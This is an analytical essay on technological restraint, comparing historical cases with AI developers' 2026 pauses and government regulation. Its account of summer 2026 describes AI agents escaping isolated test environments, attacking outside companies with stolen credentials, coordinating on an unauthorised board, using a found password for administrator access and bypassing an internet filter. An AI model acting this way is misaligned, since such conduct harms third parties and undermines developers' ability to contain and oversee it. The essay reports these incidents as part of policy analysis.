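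The protocol also survived a serious violation. Between 2012 and 2017, after the ban on most CFC production became global, atmospheric measurements revealed new emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* attributes about 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after scientists published the evidence. Monitoring stations could detect the gas without anyone's permission, but secret AI training releases no such tracer into the air.

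Restricting CFCs also benefited the countries that did it. American government estimates at the time put the benefits to Americans, mainly from preventing skin cancer, far above the costs. A country in that position may want to cut its own emissions even if others do not, so the Montreal Protocol had to overcome a weaker temptation to keep emitting than a prisoner's dilemma would create. An AI agreement modelled on it would need most governments to believe that AI posed a similarly large danger to their own citizens. It would also need an equivalent of the substitutes for CFCs, perhaps a safer way to build AI that was nearly as useful, so that companies could comply and still make money.

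### Nuclear power

No treaty limits civilian nuclear power, and countries have made very different choices about it. France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear plants, following a plan its government adopted in the 1970s without a parliamentary debate. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster. Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990, and in a 2011 referendum 94 percent of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. Germany decided to phase out its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and closed the last of them in 2023.

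The United States almost stopped building nuclear plants without ever deciding to give up nuclear power. Heninger's case study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), describes how local protesters defeated a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, which helped build a national movement. The movement could not stop nuclear power in Congress, but the federal regulator kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. By 2023, only two reactors begun after 1978 had been built, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

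To estimate what the United States lost by limiting nuclear power, Heninger supposes that nuclear plants replaced a fifth of the country's electricity generation, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year. He thinks that under better regulation nuclear power could be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, which would save $16 billion a year. Air pollution from coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, compared with 0.03 for nuclear power, so the switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, it would save almost no money directly and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

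The larger figures depend on generous assumptions. By 2022 coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity, so the first estimate requires nuclear power to replace nearly all coal power. The $20 saving also assumes that regulation explains most of the high cost of building reactors. South Korea builds them for about a quarter of the American price, which supports this, but reactors may also be inherently expensive to build. AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, blames both technological complexity and government policy for nuclear power's failure to compete.

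Germany provides better evidence, because its nuclear plants were already built and so construction costs did not matter. AI Impacts cites an estimate by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that closing half of them cost $1.6 billion a year in higher operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage. They also estimate that the closures caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. They put the benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, at about $0.2 billion. On these figures the restraint did considerable harm, although people who place a much higher value on avoiding a rare disaster would disagree.

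The response to Fukushima also suggests that a frightening accident can change policy without improving it. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident. Korzekwa notes that much of the public likewise took Chernobyl as a reason to abolish nuclear power, when it could have been a reason to design safer reactors. An AI accident might produce strong political will for restraint, but not necessarily restraint that reduces the danger.

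The US is now loosening its limits on nuclear power, partly because of AI. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the nuclear regulator, and supporters of the reform want new reactors to power data centres. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that weaker regulation could lead officials to accept more exposure to radiation.

### Heritable gene editing

Heritable editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that later generations inherit the change. The Asilomar organisers had kept human genetic engineering off their agenda, but the question became urgent around 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool. *Trust in Science* notes that the discussion followed the same path as in the 1970s, from informal talks to a published call for a ban and then a large conference. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit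 declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Many countries already prohibited the practice, and Congress barred the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. His edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and doctors already had safer ways to keep a father's HIV from infecting his children. Several American scientists had known of his plans but had not reported them publicly.

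Chinese researchers and foreign scientists quickly condemned the experiment. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, by which time a third edited child had been born, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime. The norm against implanting edited embryos failed to prevent the experiment, but the punishment probably discouraged others. China enforced the norm in this case, although critics of AI agreements often expect its government to ignore international norms. However, the experiment had given China no military or economic advantage, so the government gave up little by punishing him.

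Grace considers heritable gene editing a notable case because countries have barely pursued it, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. They have probably given up little value so far, because couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can usually have embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Editing for health or intelligence might be worth much more, but scientists cannot yet do it reliably. For now, the restraint mainly protects future children from editing errors that they would pass on to their own children. It is not yet clear whether the restraint would last if editing became safe and people wanted it.

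### Challenge trials and geoengineering

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, rather than waiting for them to catch the disease. Korzekwa says such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier, saving many thousands of lives. Researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on conventional trials.

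Nobody banned these trials, and researchers ran at least 60 of them for various diseases between 1970 and 2018. But ethics boards have to approve them. American law has required such boards since 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Korzekwa points out that officials get blamed for approving a trial that goes wrong but rarely for blocking a useful one. The same incentive could make an AI regulator cautious even when large profits were at stake, but it could also make the regulator too cautious. Grace's example of excessive caution is the FDA's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

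The benefit lost in the pandemic is disputed. AI Impacts estimates it at between 100,000 and a million lives and at least a trillion dollars. But researchers would first have needed time to prepare a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose. Trials on young, healthy volunteers could not have shown how well a vaccine protected the elderly, and regulators would still have wanted large safety trials. Vaccine makers also had little to gain from an earlier start, since demand would be enormous anyway.

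Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa puts its possible benefits at $1–10 trillion a year and its cost at $1–10 billion. No country has deployed it, and scientists and activists have prevented most outdoor experiments. In 2021, for example, objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Europe, helped stop a Harvard team from testing its equipment over Sweden. Opponents often argue that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but Korzekwa replies that this is partly because they have opposed even small experiments.

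Spraying poses serious risks because it could change rainfall in countries that never agreed to it, weaken efforts to cut emissions, and cause rapid warming if it suddenly stopped. Nobody has measured these risks, so it is unclear whether the restraint has done good. It may also have done little harm so far, because geoengineering would work within months or years and governments could still decide to use it later. The norm among scientists was less stable than the lack of experiments suggests. After the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea in 2006, the number of papers on it increased more than twentyfold within two years.

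### What the cases have in common

| Case | Incentive to go ahead | Number of actors | Detectability | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientific prestige, growing profits | Many laboratories, few funders | Limited | Safer strains and laboratories | Short pause, then rules that were soon relaxed |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Large market | Few big producers, many countries | Good, from the air | Yes, from the same companies | Use down almost 99%, one large violation |
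| Nuclear power | Disputed, perhaps billions a year | Dozens of countries | Very good | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Abandoned in some countries, not in others |
| Heritable gene editing | Small now, perhaps large later | Many laboratories and clinics | Poor | Embryo testing | One known breach, punished |
| Challenge trials | Large for the public, small for companies | Drug companies and ethics boards | Good | Ordinary trials | Rare, and late for covid |
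| Geoengineering | Large for the world, unclear for any one country | Few countries able to act at scale | Good at scale | Cutting emissions | Few experiments, no large-scale use |
| Baruch Plan | Very high military value | Two main powers | Good with access | None | No agreement |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Very high military value | Five nuclear powers, many potential ones | Good at declared sites | Allies' protection | Nine nuclear powers |
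| Biological Weapons Convention | Low for the US, high for the Soviet Union | Many | Poor | Nuclear weapons | Large secret violation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Falling for the major powers | Many | Good for large stocks | Other weapons | Declared stocks destroyed, some use |

In most of the cases where restraint lasted, the people who held back had another way to get much of what they wanted. Companies sold other refrigerants instead of CFCs, utilities burned coal and gas instead of building nuclear plants, and couples had embryos tested rather than edited. A government that expects frontier AI to decide its military position has no obvious substitute, so its situation is closer to that of the Soviet Union in 1946. Detectability seems to matter less than one might expect. Nuclear plants are easy to see, but other countries still build them, and the norm against heritable editing has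 mostly held even though a clinic could easily hide the practice.

These patterns are weak evidence because both collections mostly contain cases in which somebody held back. AI Impacts' fourteen cases might come from twenty tempting technologies or a thousand, and the list would look the same. To estimate how often restraint works, researchers would need to choose technologies that looked tempting at some date, regardless of what happened next, and count the cases in which people held back.

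Leaded petrol shows why it matters to include failed attempts at restraint. In 1925, after several workers making the lead additive had died, its American producer suspended sales and the US Surgeon General called a conference of scientists and industry. There were few producers, health experts had warned of the danger, and ethanol was a possible substitute. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. The US did not finish removing lead from petrol for cars until 1996. A list of only successes would include Asilomar but omit leaded petrol, so readers might credit Asilomar's moratorium and conference with an outcome that had other causes.

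Collections may also undercount restraint, since people forget abandoned projects, as Maas argued about weapons. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

It is also hard to tell how tempting each technology was. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that his cases demonstrate strong resistance to temptation. Geoengineering might be worth trillions to the world, but no company could charge the world for it, and a utility that builds a reactor earns nothing from most of the lives that nuclear power would save. AI companies can charge for their products, and can do so quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* notes that a developer can train and release an AI system within a year, which makes the benefits much easier to realise than those of nuclear power.

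The harm from most of these technologies grows with the amount in use, so partial restraint helps. The ozone layer could recover despite some illegal CFC production, and Italy could reduce its own risk of a nuclear accident while France kept building reactors. But Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a limit that most countries observed could still fail completely.

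## What AI companies have done when caution was costly

Regulators, voters and research funders imposed most of the civilian limits described above. Much of the restraint on frontier AI has so far come from the developers themselves, who first published promises and then, in 2026, stopped some of their own work.

### Promises and revisions

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of what the industry now calls safety frameworks. These documents consist mainly of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the company will hold the model back until it has put specified safeguards in place. Other leading developers later published their own frameworks.

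At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu of China, promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. The agreement had no penalties. Some companies missed the deadline, and xAI met it only with a draft.

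Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended the roughness of these frameworks. He argued that a mature understanding of AI risk could take decades, so companies should adopt imperfect commitments early and revise them as problems appear, as they do with their products. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, suggested that critics pay less attention to rigour and more to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. That seems reasonable for a young field, but it makes compliance hard to judge, because a company can present a weaker promise as a better-informed one.

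*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on an earlier set of promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent of the available points, but the average was about half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' parameters from theft. The researchers used only public information, so a company with a low score may have done work it did not disclose.

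Promises that could delay a product are a harder test. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help novices build biological weapons, so it released the model under stricter protections than any earlier one. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* noted that Anthropic had so far kept to its policy, but that it alone judged its compliance and could change the policy at will. It had already dropped part of an earlier commitment. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy that before it reached the level of protection that Opus 4 triggered, it would define the level above. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that its current policy set capability thresholds for the higher level, but the current policy did not include the detailed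 warning signs that the original had promised.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the new policy dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy resembles Carlsmith's idea of burning a lead, and it constrains Anthropic least when the race is close, which is when Armstrong's model predicts the strongest temptation to cut precautions.

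### What a company loses by waiting

When Anthropic released Opus 4, its revenue was running at a little over $2 billion a year. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the IPO prospectus published on 26 October, reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. That was 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, and Mowshowitz considered it disappointing. Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) gives revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months, which implies about $5 billion in the first quarter. When a company is growing this fast, delaying a product by three months means missing a much larger market than it would have a year earlier.

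Anthropic must also pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Mowshowitz. That averages $45–64 billion a year, about as much as its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could easily survive a delay of a few weeks, but it could not stop growing for long without finding another way to pay for the computing.

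Outside shareholders can't simply order Anthropic to move faster, because one special share gives the founders, voting together, 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters for as long as the share exists. This control gives the founders room to accept the financial cost of caution, but it doesn't remove that cost. Investors can still sell their shares, which makes raising money more expensive and reduces the value of employees' stock.

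A delay can also let a rival catch up, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, after judging it too dangerous for the public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on the company, quotes Amodei's later estimate that the delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

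The prospectus warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its own business. Each company thus has some commercial reason to want the others to be careful. It has a weaker reason to be careful itself, because competitors would bear part of the damage from its mistakes, much like the hazard externality in Gan's model.

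### The breaches of summer 2026

In early June, three days after Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed to sell shares, it published a post saying the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development and promising to help build the systems for a credible slowdown. The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Neither company announced a pause. In July, both endorsed their employees' open letter about preparing to pace AI research (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

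The pauses came after a series of security failures. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking skills test escaped an environment that should have been isolated and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. KTVU reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own systems were responsible.

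METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them. According to Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to such a board, and discovered it only because of the attack.

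Other developers then found similar problems. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had hacked three organisations. Meta reported on 5 August that a configuration error had given its Muse model internet access during a security test. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

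On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers, with a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

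Anthropic suspended some security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier environments in which its models do reinforcement learning. Fortune reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had shown a pattern of "motivated reasoning", holding on to the belief that it was in a simulation while it acted against real targets. Anthropic's prospectus later described four models that spent 10 to 34 hours inside real computer systems. One of them found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access, and viewed someone's personal data. NDTV reported in *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* that Anthropic blamed an error in a test run with an outside partner and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

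### Amodei's September essay and OpenAI's second pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called on companies to admit outside evaluators, on governments and industry to control the pace of AI together, and on the US to seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to act alone only on the first, by letting evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

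Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that Altman answered, "we need to pace the frontier", and promised to give evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed in July that frontier models should have to pass a testing gate.

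Agreement in principle did not slow product releases. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. But on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had also paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This pause was broader than the one in August, and OpenAI gave no end date. It said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

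A few days later OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Shelving a finished product without naming a new release date is a clearer commercial sacrifice than briefly pausing training.

Competitors' responses varied more. Google restricted initial access to its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, when it announced the model on 30 September (Business Today, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). Meta published the parameters of Muse Glimmer in August, five days after disclosing its own hacking incident (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*). Meta cannot reverse that decision, whereas a company can release a withheld model later. xAI released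 Grok 4.6 two days after Muse Glimmer, and DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash model on 21 August (Bloomberg, 2026, *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8*). Nearly all the known pauses in training were therefore at the two leading companies, while some of those behind them kept releasing models.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November Amodei announced the delay described in the introduction, which moved the start of pretraining from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was still dissatisfied in January. According to Mathur, the company had already moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, and is using the time to move more than 100 further employees, including senior technical leaders. Mathur says it has also built restricted computing clusters to protect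 its models' parameters, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research into making later models more capable. During the wait, researchers may use the new model for alignment and security work, and they can continue capability research with older models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the wait a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement. He wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as Anthropic does.

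Anthropic postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, which Amodei said had led to "costly delays" (Scripps News). The pause did not cover every model, since updated versions of Mythos and Fable came out on 9 November. Tech Trenches describes the pause as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic can better detect misuse.

### How much progress six weeks represents

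Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In a data insight on the trend of the index's frontier (September 2026), it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, six weeks are worth

14 × 6/52 ≈ 1.6 points

GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later. The delay corresponds to about a tenth of that 17-point difference.

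Even this estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that all progress at Anthropic stopped during the delay. The company postponed one large training run but continued smaller experiments and work on existing models. If Lifland's group is right that such a delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, the same yearly rate gives about a tenth of a point. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, since the index doesn't measure danger directly, but they suggest that the effect of a delay depends heavily on what other work the company continues.

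METR spent from August to October reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the gain came from AI itself, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If the pace of progress really has doubled, a delay of weeks means giving up more capability than it would have a year ago, and it also gives safety researchers less time for each step in capability.

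A six-week delay might still be useful. Fixing security flaws before training starts protects the new model from its first day, and moving engineers to safety work could have effects that outlast the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, and it is about half of a three-month lead, so a company can give up a large competitive advantage even if the delay slows AI progress only a little.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

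On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which develops the idea Pachocki proposed eight days earlier. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and want developers to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Like Pachocki, they would tie the first threshold to monitoring.

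The two argue that OpenAI has been making safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. They say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but give no figure. OpenAI is in the position of a firm that would slow down if it could see others doing the same. It has begun publishing its models' perplexity scores as a first step towards a shared measure.

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Developers divide text into pieces differently, and some texts are easier to predict than others, so scores are comparable only if companies use the same hidden test text and convert the results to a common unit. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without lowering its perplexity, which is a good reason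 for OpenAI's plan to use other tests as well.

The larger gap is political. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post names no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the rules. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific about enforcement. It had already suggested that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability, with an international authority to inspect the largest projects. Altman acknowledged that the new proposal was "a high-level idea, and the details will matter a lot" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

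### What the rise in Anthropic's shares shows

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, from $91.88 to $106.45. Several things besides the delay moved the price that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution, or even that the delay cost nothing.

AI shares were recovering from a sell-off. CNA's *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained more than 7 percent and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, gained almost 9 percent. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, so they had more to recover. If Anthropic would have risen as much as CoreWeave without any news of its own, about 7 percentage points of its gain are still unexplained.

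Forced buying by index funds may account for some of that rise. The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading on 30 November, and funds that copy an index have to buy the shares in it (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*). The timing partly fits this explanation. The essay was out before the market opened, but The Korea Times' *Wall St rises as AI rebound continues, though November losses loom* (2026) puts the gain at only 8.5 percent at 11:30, and nearly half of the day's rise came later.

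Anthropic had also disclosed in the October prospectus that it was postponing the pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month, so investors could have taken much of the cost into account before the shares began trading.

The direct cost may also be too small to detect in the share price. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $8 billion in six weeks. Nobody expected it to lose all of that, because its existing products stayed on sale, but even that loss would have been roughly half a percent of its market value. The shares often move more than that in an hour. Losing its position to a rival could hurt the company more, but investors would learn about that only over the following months.

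The rise shows that investors did not treat this announcement as a disaster. But they may have reacted calmly because the delay was short, so the rise is weak evidence of how they would react if Anthropic announced a six-month delay.

### Why the companies held back

Some evidence supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top. Other developers wrote safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators shortly after Anthropic made the same promise. Safety frameworks can also give a company a financial reason to prepare safeguards early. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its policy had this effect, because without finished safeguards it would have to withhold new models from customers.

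However, the safety practices that spread were mostly the less demanding ones. The frameworks did not commit any company to a delay it could not cancel, and Anthropic itself weakened its promise to pause. Mowshowitz writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts the evidence from recruitment, since candidates may praise a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which gives its rivals a false idea of how much the practice matters. OpenAI responded to the November delay by proposing common standards, but did not announce a matching delay.

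Incidents better explain the timing of the August and September pauses, since both companies paused the kinds of training or testing involved. A pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher welcomed the summer pauses but, according to Fortune, asked the companies to act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events" next time. Legal risk also gave companies a reason for caution. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm its models caused, and US regulators were already investigating the industry.

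If Amodei is right that none of the incidents prompted the November delay, they can't fully explain it. But they had made the danger concrete. The security work protects the public, and it also helps Anthropic keep its lead by preventing thieves from copying its model. Some of what looks like sacrifice is therefore self-interest, which makes it more likely to last.

Critics see this as publicity. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts, and that the company's warnings this year have repeatedly come close to a product launch or a financing event. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly describes Anthropic's safety message as a way of strengthening its market position. Tech Trenches adds that the rules Amodei proposes would burden a rich company less than a newcomer trying to catch up. It also compares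 the essay with a narrower draft bill that Anthropic had promoted privately in Congress. Under that draft, the government could have asked a court to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

This criticism is strongest on claims that outsiders cannot verify, such as the 14-day wait. It is weaker on whether the delay happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties, and Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something. The coincidences in timing are also less telling than they look, because a company that releases models every few weeks while preparing to sell shares will find it hard to avoid publishing an essay close to a launch or financing event.

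The pauses and delays differ in how well they fit each explanation:

| What the company held back | How long | What came before | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | About four months | Its own judgement of the danger | Yes |
| OpenAI: training to prepare models for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack | No |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks | Three organisations hacked | No |
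| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | No end date given | Agent evaded an internet filter | Only partly |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given | Poor results in internal tests | Yes |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No specific incident, says Amodei | No |

The two withheld releases are the best evidence that these companies will give up something valuable, since customers could see that the products were missing. In both cases, the company had already finished the model and observed its dangers. A decision to delay training has to be based on forecasts rather than tests, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

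Neither making a written promise nor dropping one reliably predicted what a company would do. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in February but delayed a training run nine months later, although Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. He was right about the larger plan, since Amodei still wants a law that binds every frontier developer and told readers that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". If Anthropic's safety work is unfinished in January, another six weeks of waiting will hurt the company more than the first six did, because they will use up whatever lead it has left.

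## What governments have done, and with what means

Governments have restricted the use of AI more often than its development. Most laws on frontier models only make developers publish information and report accidents. The European Union and China can also keep a model off their markets, but their AI laws do not clearly allow any authority to stop its training before release.

### Rules on use

In China, rules on AI services that imitate people took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required companies to remind users after two hours of continuous use that they were talking to a machine, and to have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide. As the date approached, ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, prepared to switch off humanlike custom agents that people were using, according to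 the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). But they kept the underlying models and could go on improving them.

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, including scoring people by their social behaviour, indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and, with some exceptions, reading people's emotions at work or school. Companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

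The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Companies that sell AI for hiring or lending decisions, for example, had expected to meet requirements on testing, records and human oversight from August 2026. They now have until December 2027, and makers of products such as medical devices have until August 2028. The technical standards for compliance were late, so the delay spares companies from guessing what officials will accept. It also leaves job applicants and borrowers without these protections for another 16 months.

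California has banned dismissals decided by AI alone. An employer can presumably comply by having a manager confirm the decision, so the effect will depend on how closely managers check the software's recommendations.

Rules like these are fairly easy to enforce, because customers can see a banned service and a dismissed worker can complain. They also threaten only a small part of a large developer's income. A limit on training is harder to enforce because training happens out of public view, and it threatens more of the developer's income because training determines what the company can sell next year.

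### Who can keep a model off the market

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks found, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents and run its own tests on a model, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 3 percent of a full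 year's turnover would be about $2 billion.

These powers depend on the company offering the model in the EU. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a developer could train a dangerous model in the US, use it there to build the next one, and never come under the Commission's authority. The Commission may also hesitate to use its strongest power, withdrawing a model, because European customers would lose access while people elsewhere kept using it. But the threat of losing such a large market gives developers a reason to cooperate.

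Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the law's requirements.

Since 2023, China has required some companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering generative AI to the public. Officials can use this system to hold back a chatbot's release, and they have used it to control political content as well as to address safety. The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

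The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on the subject. A week later, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. For now, British officials can test a frontier model only if its developer agrees, and they have no special power to delay its release if the results concern them.

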